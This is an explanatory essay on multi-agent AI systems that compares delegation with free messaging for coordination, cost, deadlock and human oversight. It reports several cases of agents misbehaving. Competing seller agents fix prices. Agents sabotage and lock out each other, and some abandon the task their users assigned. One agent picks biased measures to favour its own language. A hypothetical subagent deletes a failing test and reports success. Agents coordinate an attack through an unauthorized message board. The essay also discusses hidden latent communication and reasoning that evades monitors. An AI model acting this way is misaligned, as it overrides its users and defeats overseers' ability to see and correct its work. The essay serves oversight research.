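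Making agents more suspicious isn't a complete solution, since Anthropic's hidden-profile test rewarded groups for believing a lone dissenter. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a better model can do better on both.

### Identical models make similar choices

Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

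This similarity probably arose because the agents ran on the same model with nearly the same context. Messaging didn't cause it and, at least in the second case, didn't remove it. A parent that starts five copies of one model with the same brief has the same problem, and five matching results may be little more evidence than one. Changing the model or the brief should help more than changing how the agents are connected.

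The lack of a channel did seem to matter in another experiment, where agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity had no other way to coordinate and flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it says this would depend on the agents' motives and how willing the model is to cooperate. In a repeated game where everyone loses if all the players betray each other, agents that could talk still settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once.

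Messaging is more clearly the cause when agents change a correct answer because others disagree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies communication failures between agents, recommends preserving disagreement and checking the evidence behind each claim. A parent agent can avoid this conformity by collecting every answer before any subagent sees the others.

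### Sellers that agree on a price

Anthropic also tested agents that were supposed to compete. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. In such a market, sellers normally undercut each other until they charge little more than the wholesale price.

When the agents had a private channel, they started cooperating almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

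Anthropic then removed all direct communication, including the private channel the agents had used to make an explicit agreement. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because competing sellers also match prices and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were.

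This fits Drexler's list of what makes collusion easier. The sellers were similar, and they repeatedly made decisions that the others could observe. Delegation keeps workers from messaging each other, but that may not be enough to prevent collusion when they all act in the same public place.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In these experiments, the agents either had compatible instructions or knew that they were competitors. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

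All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model:

| Model | How the runs ended |
| :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force, with one agent locking out the others, or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes with a truce after one agent had already won by force |
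| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already won by force |

These conflicts started because the agents had incompatible orders and could change the same server, not because they exchanged messages. Communication helped to end many of them. Agents left explanations and apologies in files and in the notes attached to code changes, cleaned up the damage, and asked for a person to step in. The older models could also leave such notes but usually didn't resolve the conflict, partly because, according to Anthropic, they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do.

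Agents can agree to a truce that their users didn't want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language, and the losers then gave up the task their users had assigned. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users.

A single parent agent could have prevented the conflict by noticing that the three orders were incompatible before giving them out, but it could also have caused the same conflict by writing careless briefs. Subagents that can't contact each other might also take longer to find out why their work keeps disappearing. The most direct remedies are to let only one agent change the server and to have agents stop and ask when they find someone else's work in the way.

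### Which failures belong to which scheme

MAST, a widely used classification of failures in groups of agents, shows that delegation and free messaging have much in common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from records of failed runs and then applied it to 1,642 traces in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three categories. About 44% of the failures were in system design, such as disobeying the task or repeating steps. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent had said, and 24% were in checking the work.

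Most of the systems had a hierarchy or a star, and they ran on older models. The 32% therefore can't show how often agents in a mesh misunderstand each other. Cemri and colleagues didn't design MAST to compare the two schemes, but several of its failures would take a different form in each:

| Failure in MAST | Likely form under delegation | Likely form with free messaging |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Not asking for clarification | A subagent guesses because it can't ask before it returns | An agent could ask but doesn't, or asks the wrong agent |
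| Ignoring another agent's input | The parent overlooks part of a return | An agent overlooks a message or reads it too late |
| Repeating steps | The parent sends a new subagent to repeat a failed attempt | Several agents do the same work, or keep discussing it |
| Missing or incomplete checks | The parent accepts a return without evidence | Each agent assumes that another has checked |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents that all criticized each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in a fixed sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that open exchange mainly leads to misalignment between agents, while a strict sequence mainly leads to missing checks. These are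 only individual cases. A parent agent that reads all its subagents' results also has a chance to check them, which agents in a sequence lack.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three failures in MAST depend on agents sharing one process and don't arise when each has its own context: losing the conversation's history, restarting the conversation, and repeating steps. The claim seems too strong for repeated steps, since 16 separate agents fixed the same bug in Carlini's compiler project. The failures the paper adds to MAST's list are more convincing. Agents with private contexts may never discover that another agent could help, or may choose whom to ask from the wording of a description. They may also treat a second report as confirmation without checking it, or detect a problem and do nothing about it.

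Cemri and colleagues found that adding checks improved results but didn't eliminate the failures. In the login review, the most useful extra check would be to try logging in to a locked account. Any agent could do this, and the result wouldn't depend on which agents had read the old document.

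## Predicting when a run will end and what it will cost

A group of agents can do good work and still take much longer or cost much more than its user expected. Before starting one, a user may want to know whether it will finish, what it will cost, how long it will take, and whether a second run would give the same result. These are separate questions. A ten-minute time limit guarantees that the login review ends, but it may end without an answer. A token limit limits the cost but not the time, because an agent waiting for a slow test uses hardly any tokens. And a review that always takes five minutes and costs a dollar could still approve a change in one run and reject it in the next.

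### Two models from programming

Programmers faced these questions long before language models, because ordinary programs also do several things at once. Akka's *Coordination patterns*, documentation for a platform that runs agents, compares delegation to fork-and-join, in which a program splits a task into subtasks and collects their results. It compares collaboration between equal agents to the actor model.

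Structured concurrency is a strict form of fork-and-join. Its main rule, stated in *JEP 525*, a proposal for the Java programming language (Bateman, Klang and Pressler, 2025), is that concurrent subtasks all return to the task that started them. In the proposal's example, a server looks up a customer and an order at the same time. In older code, if the customer lookup fails, the order lookup keeps running even though its result is now useless. Under structured concurrency, the failure of one lookup cancels the other, and cancelling the whole request cancels both. The server can't move on until both have stopped, so no subtask outlives its parent. Subtasks can have their own subtasks, and a programmer can set one deadline for a whole branch of the tree.

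In the 2018 essay *Notes on structured concurrency*, the programmer njs explains what goes wrong without this rule. If any function may leave a task running in the background, a programmer can't tell when a function's work is over without reading all the code it uses. An error in a background task also has no caller to go to, so many programs drop it.

The same rule is useful for agents. Once a parent knows that every subagent has returned its result and stopped, it can run the final tests without the risk that one is still editing files. But agents can break the rule by accident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents given harmless requests readily started background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into unbounded ones. Cancelling a subtask doesn't always end it, either. In Java, a subtask that ignores the signal to stop can hold up its parent forever.

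In the actor model, each process has private memory and a mailbox. When it reads a message, it can send messages, start new processes, or change how it will respond to the next message. Messages from different senders can arrive in any order, and a process can keep running after the one that created it stops. This suits work with no natural end, such as handling security alerts, but the model has no built-in way to define when the whole job is over.

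### How the order of messages changes the result

Suppose a speed reviewer and a security reviewer both write to a third agent, which can release the login change to users. The speed reviewer says that repeat logins are eight times faster and that the change is ready, but the security reviewer says that locked accounts can still log in.

The release agent holds the change and asks for a fix if the security message arrives first, but releases the change before reading the warning if the speed message arrives first. The reviewers did the same work and sent the same messages in both cases, so the outcome may depend on which test server was a few seconds slower.

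The order of the reviewers' findings matters much less if the parent waits for both before deciding. But a parent that acts on the first one it receives has the same problem as the release agent.

Ten messages from ten senders can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Most would probably lead to the same result, but a developer can't test them all to find the ones that don't.

### Waiting forever

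Agents that depend on each other can also deadlock, which means that each is waiting for another and none can continue. For example, the security reviewer might be waiting for the speed reviewer's measurements, the speed reviewer for the test reviewer to finish with the test server, and the test reviewer for the security reviewer's list of attacks to try.

In pure delegation, agents can't form such a circle among themselves. A parent waits only for the subagents below it, so the chain of waits always ends at an agent that isn't waiting for another agent. But something outside the tree can complete a circle, as OpenAI warns in its example code. Over an ordinary web connection, OpenAI's interface ends a response only when every agent has finished or paused for a tool that the developer's application has to run. The application then sends the tool's result in its next request. If the root agent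 waits for a subagent that needs such a result, the subagent waits for the application, and the application waits for the response to end, which can't happen while the root is waiting. OpenAI's example avoids this by telling the root agent to finish its turn instead of waiting. Developers can also use a persistent connection, which lets the application send the result while the response is still running.

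*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how often language models deadlock in the dining philosophers puzzle. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

When five agents running on the same model moved simultaneously without communicating, they deadlocked in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and somewhere in between with the other three models. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%, so none of the models did better than chance. Taking turns eliminated deadlocks for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of the turn-taking games, mostly because its agents kept choosing to wait until time ran out, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count as a deadlock.

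One round of messages before each move hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst case, which still deadlocked in 87% of games. Three rounds eliminated the deadlocks. A rule that told half the agents to reach for the right fork first and the other half to reach for the left also eliminated them, without any messages. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, and newer models may do better. But the difference between one round and three suggests that messaging helps only if agents have enough time to agree on a plan before they act.

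### Staying busy without progress

Agents can also keep working without getting any closer to finishing, which programmers call a livelock. Suppose the security reviewer makes the login service query the database every time, and the speed reviewer removes the query because it is slow. The test reviewer notices each change and asks both to check the code again. A livelock is harder to detect than a deadlock because every agent is active, so an alarm for idle agents won't go off.

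In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Fourteen were chats between agents with no limit on turns, while five involved delegation, feedback from an evaluator, or the code that runs agents. They don't report how many projects used each scheme, so these counts don't show that messaging is riskier. Nearly half of the loops were retries or repeated tool calls, which can also trap a single agent. An assistant from NVIDIA, for example, prompts its model to "respond with a real output" whenever the model returns nothing usable, with no limit on retries. The search identified where endless loops could happen but didn't measure how often they did.

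A program with a limit can still loop forever if the limit is in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues point out that capping an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop in which an evaluator keeps sending the work back. If a writing agent may take up to 20 turns per draft and a reviewer can ask for any number of drafts, the total number of turns has no limit.

### Is delegation predictable?

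A tree of subagents makes it easy to calculate the maximum size of a run. If each agent can start at most k subagents in total and there are at most d layers of subagents, the tree has at most 1 + k + k² + … + k^d agents, including the parent at the top. If each agent can also take at most s steps, the run has at most s times that many steps. With k = 5, d = 2 and s = 200, there are at most 31 agents and 6,200 steps. If each step also has a token limit, the cost has a maximum too.

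All of these limits are necessary. Without d, subagents can keep starting subagents. Without k, a parent can start one round after another, and without s, a single agent can loop forever. Real systems often limit only some of them. The table compares OpenAI's interface with OpenClaw, the agent toolkit *EffGen* (2026), the coding system *Sema Code* (2026) and the research system *ArcticSwarm* (2026):

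| System | Layers of subagents | Number of subagents | Other limits |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | 3 active at once by default, no fixed limit on the total | Its usual cap on tool calls doesn't work with multiple agents |
| OpenClaw | The user sets a maximum | 5 active at once per parent by default | |
| *EffGen* | 3 by default | 5 active at once by default | 2 retries by default |
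| *Sema Code* | 1 | | |
| *ArcticSwarm* | | 16 over the whole run | A time budget, 1,200 turns for the orchestrator and 200 for a subagent |

A limit on active subagents restricts how fast a run spends money, but not the total it spends. Under OpenAI's default limit, a parent could start three subagents, wait for them to finish, and repeat this indefinitely. One of OpenAI's example programs therefore sets a time limit of four minutes. OpenClaw's limit applies separately to each parent, so the number of agents active at once can also grow with each layer of subagents.

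Even a full set of limits gives only a maximum, which is a poor forecast. A run allowed up to 6,200 steps might take 80 or 3,000. If the user sets the maximum close to what a typical run needs, the program will cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

A run can also end on time and lose most of its work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code 354 programming tasks, with and without subagents. In one task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The parent wrote the shared code, and after 17.5 minutes it divided the tool's 22 commands among 20 subagents. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming the subagents had up to two hours. Two finished within ten minutes, but the parent did nothing with their results while it waited for the rest. The deadline stopped the run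 before the parent had combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

The run was predictable in that it ended when it was supposed to. The parent needed access to its own deadline so it could give the subagents less time than it had left, and it needed a way to use partial results. The latest version of Java's structured concurrency has an option that lets a task return a result when time runs out.

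Li and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect subagents to save time. They compared the average times of three products with and without subagents on four of their benchmarks. The version with subagents was slower in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Average token use with subagents was 1.41 to 3.31 times the level without them.

### How much repeated runs differ

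Even with limits on a tree, the model inside it can behave differently each time. Models normally choose each token partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) notes that results still vary because of how providers group requests and spread them across machines. One different word in an agent's early search can lead to different documents and a different plan.

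The best measurements of cost come from coding agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, each running as a single agent, on 500 software problems, with four runs per problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate, and the agents in them often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

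People and models are both poor at predicting how many tokens a task will use. About 7% of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated it. A parent agent would probably have similar trouble dividing a budget between subagents.

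Clearer briefs may not make costs much more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that changing the task description had no measurable effect on how much costs varied between runs. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, so if a task usually costs $10, about two-thirds of runs would cost between $7.50 and $13.40. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so the cheapest settings were also the most predictable.

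A group's total cost could in principle vary less, relative to its size, than each agent's cost. If a parent always started the same ten subagents and their costs varied independently, high and low costs would partly cancel out, so a spread of about a third for each subagent would become about a tenth for the total. But the parent is also a model, and it may start three subagents in one run and ten in the next, which would change the total far more.

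Results also vary between runs, and an average can hide this. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of a baseline agent on the same 100 tasks at temperature zero. The first run succeeded on 88 tasks and the second on 91, but the outcome changed on 15 tasks. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a multi-agent system had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 78% to 79% with two other models. The tasks with consistent outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 include 28 that failed every time.

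*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports how many tasks succeed in at least one of three runs and how many succeed in all three. The gap can be large. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run succeeds at least once in three runs 99% of the time, but in all three only 51% of the time. The higher number matters to a user who can check the result and try again, while the lower one matters to a user who needs the same job done every day.

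The order in which an agent uses its tools may be easier to predict than the inputs it gives them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a pattern in which repeated runs use the same tools in the same order but with different inputs. On harder jobs, even the order can change. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes five runs in which Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with a central orchestrator, tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. All five failed, at different stages. Some kept repeating web searches without making progress or reporting an error. In others, the orchestrator gave up on searching and had an agent write a program to fetch the prices.

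Two runs can therefore follow different paths even with a central parent. None of these studies repeated the same tasks with both a tree and a mesh, so they don't show which varies more. Free messaging does add a source of variation, because messages can arrive in a different order each time.

### The orchestrator's tax

A delegating session can also become expensive for a reason that has little to do with its subagents. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which a parent had started four subagents to reorganize part of a program. One was still running, and the other three had taken about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes, so running those three in parallel took 12 minutes instead of about 25.

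While the subagents worked, the parent suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool the parent used returned a subagent's full transcript instead of a short status report, which added tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output to the parent's context. A second check did the same.

The transcripts were expensive because they stayed in the parent's context, which the model processes again at every step. In an invented example, two transcripts of 30,000 tokens each would add 3 million tokens of processing over the parent's next 50 steps, though providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Garg was more concerned about context rot than money, because context rot can occur even when the context window has plenty of space left.

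The subagents were supposed to keep this material out of the parent's context. None of them sent a long message or returned too much. The material got in through the status check, which bypassed the return. This route is easy to overlook when estimating what delegation will cost.

Garg at first suspected that four subagents were too many. Some effort was wasted because two of them worked on the same part of the program and each had to learn how it worked. But when Garg asked the parent to review its own decisions, it said the status checks had cost the most. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so that ranking is only the parent's opinion. The case is also a single session, so it shows how such a cost can arise but not how common it is.

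Garg then added a few rules to the project's standing instructions. The parent should normally start two to four subagents at a time, shouldn't fetch a transcript to answer a simple question, and should consider merging tasks that involve the same files. Subagents shouldn't run commands that affect the whole code repository while others are working, as one had done in this session. Garg considered requiring approval before every group of subagents, but decided that people would soon approve them without looking. These rules are easy to add and adapt, but changing the tool to return a short status would prevent the problem more reliably.

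### What predictability costs

Each way of making a run more predictable takes away something an agent might have used. *Sema Code* allows only one layer of subagents, which keeps the tree small, but a subagent whose task turns out to be too big has to do it alone or return it unfinished. When *ArcticSwarm* reaches its limit of 16 subagents, it gives each new task to the next subagent that finishes. That subagent keeps its history, so the new task loses the clean context that is one of the main reasons to delegate.

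*LCM* (2026), a system for managing agents' context, tries to prevent endless delegation by requiring each subagent to state, before it delegates, which part of the work it will hand off and which part it will keep. This rule allows deeper trees than a fixed depth limit when a task needs them, but it is a weaker guarantee that delegation will end, because the model could write a convincing description of a pointless division.

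With free messaging, a developer can limit the number of rounds or make agents take turns, though taking turns delays urgent warnings. In Akka's version, a moderator decides who speaks when, which Akka describes as trading some autonomy for a predictable cadence. Without such a structure, agents may not stop reliably, even in finished products. For example, Anthropic lists shutdown among the known limitations of Claude Code's agent teams.

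A developer can also specify every permitted exchange in advance. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for doing this, with a proof that the agents never deadlock, meaning they never get stuck waiting for each other's messages. In its example, two models read a patient's notes and separately decide whether a diagnosis applies. They then exchange their reasoning until they agree or reach a round limit. The proof doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right or that each call to a model finishes, so the program still needs a time limit. An agent that notices something the developer didn't anticipate may also have no permitted message for reporting it.

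Fixed workflows apply the same idea to delegation by having the developer's program, rather than a parent agent, decide which agents run and in what order. The number of agents and the order of steps are then predictable, though each agent's cost and answer can still vary. Li and colleagues point out that the developer has to know how to divide a task before it starts, while the structure of many tasks becomes clear only during the work. A fixed login review would run the same three reviewers even if the change only corrected a spelling mistake, and it would have no second round for the security finding unless the developer had included one.

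The most predictable option is to take the model out of later runs. *Good to Go* (2026) records the tool calls from one successful run of a routine task, such as checking a system's health every ten minutes, and replays them. Each replay costs almost nothing and repeats the same steps. A recorded login review could rerun its tests on every new version, but it would never test for flaws that the first run hadn't covered.

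## What an overseer can read, trace and stop

A run can finish on time and within its budget and still do something its user would have forbidden. An overseer, meaning a person who is answerable for what the agents do, therefore needs ways to see inside the run and intervene. The two schemes in their pure forms differ on each part of this work:

| Part of oversight | Delegate-and-return | Free messaging |
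| :- | :- | :- |
| Reading what agents tell each other | One brief and one return per task | Any number of messages, often in many places |
| Tracing a result to its cause | One route between any two agents | Many possible routes |
| Assigning responsibility | Some agent assigned each task | A decision may have no clear owner |
| Limiting permissions | The program can set them for each task | Agents can combine what they are each allowed to do |
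| Halting work | Stop the parent and everything below it | Stop every agent and keep the others from restarting it |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, calls the broader property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. People can judge this from the system's actions and outputs as well as its messages.

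### Briefs and returns as inspection points

A brief is a good place to check a run because it exists before the work starts. A person or a checking program can compare it with the user's request and hold it back if something is wrong. They can also check the return before the parent uses the result. The login review has three briefs and three returns, which a person could read in a few minutes.

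Someone who reads all three briefs can also notice gaps that no single reviewer could, for example, that no reviewer was asked to check what happens to locked accounts.

The brief and the return show only what the parent agent asked for and what the subagent reported. Suppose the parent asks a subagent to get all the tests to pass, and one test keeps failing. The subagent deletes that test and returns "all tests pass". An overseer who reads only the brief and the return will find nothing wrong, because the request is reasonable and the report is literally true. The deletion appears in the record of tool calls and in the changed files.

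Tool-call records are stronger evidence than a subagent's return because the program writes them instead of the model. A subagent can claim to have tried logging in to a locked account, but the record shows whether it did. The record doesn't explain why an agent acted, so monitors often also read its reasoning, the text it writes while planning. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. Status checks filled the parent's context in Garg's session, but this monitor has its own context window, so it can read a whole transcript without using the parent's.

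### What messages add

Agents that message each other write down some things that a returned result would leave out. In the messaging version of the login review, an overseer could read that the two reviewers had changed the task, and why. Messages can also reveal intentions, as when Anthropic's competing sellers openly agreed on minimum prices.

Written records can also help after an incident. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through an unauthorized message board. METR quoted several agents' written reasoning to illustrate how an agent came across the board and joined in. But the case is also a warning about relying on messages, because overseers can monitor a channel only once they know it exists.

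There can also be too many messages for an overseer to read. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million. A person who read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 940 days. If a parent had instead given one task to each of 10,000 subagents, there would have been 20,000 briefs and returns, which would take about seven days to read at the same pace. Returns tend to be longer than messages, so the real difference would be smaller but still large.

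Messages are also scattered. An overseer who opens one agent's mailbox may find an answer without the question, and some communication isn't in any mailbox. At Cursor, an agent that deliberately broke shared code left a comment for any agents the change affected. A log of messages wouldn't include that comment. A forum is easier to follow than private mailboxes because all the posts are in one place, in order.

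An overseer who read every message would still miss most of the work, because messages, like the briefs given to subagents and the results they return, show only what agents chose to tell each other.

### Encrypted instructions in Codex

Briefs are useful to an overseer only if the overseer can read them. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI merged a change to Codex that encrypts the messages between a parent and its subagents, according to *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026), an article on a blog about Codex. Codex used to save the text of each task on the developer's computer. After the change, the model produces a message that is already encrypted, Codex passes it along, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the subagent. The developer's history contains an unreadable string, and the field that used to hold the text is empty.

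*Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, another article on the blog, explains that the encryption covers starting a subagent, sending it a message and giving it a follow-up task. A second change, on July 14, also removed the task text from the list of agents.

In July, the encryption applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in their family, and the setting that should have turned it off had no effect. Luna, the smallest, still used the older system with readable instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back to readable messages, but *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* lists it as still using encryption.

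OpenAI didn't explain the change at the time. Some developers suspected that it wanted to stop competitors from training models on the instructions, a practice called distillation. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI already encrypts other intermediate data so that later requests can use it without OpenAI storing readable text on its servers.

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed a complaint titled *Regression* on June 13. He proposed keeping the encrypted message for delivery and saving a readable copy on the developer's computer, and he built a modified version of Codex that does this. Whether OpenAI could accept the proposal depends on why it encrypts the messages. A local copy wouldn't put readable text on OpenAI's servers, so it is compatible with the privacy explanation, but it would give competitors the text they need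 for distillation.

The analyst Pareekh Jain also pointed out that developers could no longer tell whether a failure came from bad delegation, poor orchestration or the model's reasoning. Several developers reported that handoffs failed because the system couldn't decrypt the instructions, sometimes even when the parent and the subagent ran on the same model. According to *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, which cites the magazine InfoWorld, OpenAI's only reply in July was that the protocol "remains under development".

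The encryption is still part of OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers. OpenAI's guide, which now covers GPT-6.2, describes a record that leaves a developer with a partial view:

| What the developer can see | What the developer can't see |
| :- | :- |
| Which agent sent a message and which one received it | The text of the message |
| When an agent started a subagent, and the subagent's name | The task it gave the subagent |
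| Calls to the developer's own tools, with the calling agent's name | Summaries of the agents' reasoning |
| The text that subagents output | |

Access to the record can matter as much as the choice between delegation and free messaging. Here the developer gets the subagents' answers but not the questions, even though a tree of agents should be easy to inspect. A mesh that saved every message in a readable log would be more open in this respect.

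Developers can keep some records of their own. They can tell the parent to write each task to a file before it starts a subagent, though the parent may skip this step or write an inaccurate summary. A more reliable method is to start separate Codex sessions from the developer's own program, which then holds the instructions as ordinary text, but this means giving up the built-in subagents. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* also notes that Claude Code keeps its delegation messages readable on the developer's computer.

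### Communication through internal states

Anyone with the key can read encrypted text, but agents could also communicate without producing text. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list many times before it chooses the next token. One agent could pass some of these internal states, called latents, directly to another.

Returning a list of numbers instead of text is attractive because a text token holds very little information. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A list of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. These sizes are only illustrative, and the recipient could use far less than the maximum. Still, the list might preserve doubts and side discoveries that a written summary drops. But an overseer who opened it would see only numbers,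 and so could no longer inspect the subagent's work by reading what it returned.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published in September by a nonprofit that works on AI safety, warns that such designs could quickly make both reasoning and communication much harder to monitor. It asks AI companies to do three things:

1. Report how far their models' designs allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication, and have an outside party verify the report.
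2. Share their evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and let outside experts review it and run their own experiments.
3. Publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they will trade performance against monitorability.

The reports would also cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Redwood Research wants the public to learn about a risky design before a company has built its products around it.

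Redwood Research suggests using opaque serial depth, an idea from Google DeepMind, to measure how much room a model has for reasoning that no monitor can read. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out, with each step building on the last, without putting anything into words.

Redwood Research acknowledges that depth doesn't fully capture communication between agents. A model stores internal results for text it has already processed in its KV cache. If one agent received part of another's cache, a lot of hidden information could pass between them with hardly any increase in depth. Companies should therefore also disclose whether their agents exchange latents, keep shared memories as latents, or receive parts of each other's caches.

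The proposal relies on companies to cooperate and to reveal some intellectual property. Redwood Research tries to limit how much they reveal by letting the outside party interview employees instead of examining the design itself. It says companies are beginning to explore these designs, which is much weaker than evidence that today's products use them. Its sketch of possible tests concentrates on single models' reasoning and actions, so the proposal is least developed on communication between agents.

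### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Ordinary models are also doing more without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One of their tests measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without any written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the paper, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models tested could solve only problems that take about 6 minutes. These times describe how hard the problems are for people and don't show that the model could plan a long project without writing anything.

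Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary work.

These results apply to both schemes, because a subagent and a peer can each do thinking that never appears in a trace. That makes the record of actions more important. An overseer may not be able to read how an agent decided that locked accounts were safe, but can still check whether the agent tested one.

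Written messages could also become less useful if agents stopped using plain language. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues saw this happen in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), where two small models learned to negotiate over objects such as books and hats. When both models kept learning from rewards, their messages drifted away from normal English, so the researchers kept one model fixed. The models were rewarded for getting a good deal, which doesn't require sentences a person can understand.

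Those models were far simpler than today's agents, so the experiment shows that training can cause drift but not that it is happening now. The messages that Anthropic quotes from its 2026 experiments are in ordinary English. Jha and colleagues' small teams had a reason to be brief, but most of them just sent each other their numbers. The risk seems greatest where developers train agents together and reward only the result. To check for it, people would need to read samples of messages during training.

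### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

To find out why a result is wrong, an overseer works backward through the traces, which have to show what each agent had read before each action.

In a star, a claim can get from one subagent to another only through the parent. In a mesh of ten agents, it can go directly, through any one of the eight others, or through two of them in 8 × 7 = 56 ways. That makes 65 routes, without counting longer ones. Accurate timestamps rule out many of them, because an agent can't have acted on a message it hadn't read yet. But if an agent received the same claim from several senders, it can be unclear which message convinced it.

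*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the decisive mistake in each run marked by hand. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The best method in the paper identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Giving a model the whole record at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step. The models tested are now old, so these 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do.

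The definition also simplifies the problem. In the earlier example of a false claim, the security reviewer believed an outdated document, and the parent accepted the reviewer's report without evidence. Correcting either mistake would have fixed the final review. Who&When would count the reviewer's mistake because it came first. But making the parent ask for evidence may be the better repair, since that would catch other mistakes too.

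Qi and colleagues argue that finding by hand which agent and step caused a failure becomes impractical as runs get longer and agents depend more on each other. They also point out that how agents work together affects which failures an observer can see and explain, a connection that earlier surveys hardly explored. Failures should be easier to diagnose in a tree of delegated subagents than in a mesh of agents that message each other freely, but it isn't clear by how much.

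### Who is responsible

Even when an overseer can find the agent that made a mistake, a person or a company has to answer for it, because an agent can't pay for damage or lose its job. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine this kind of accountability.

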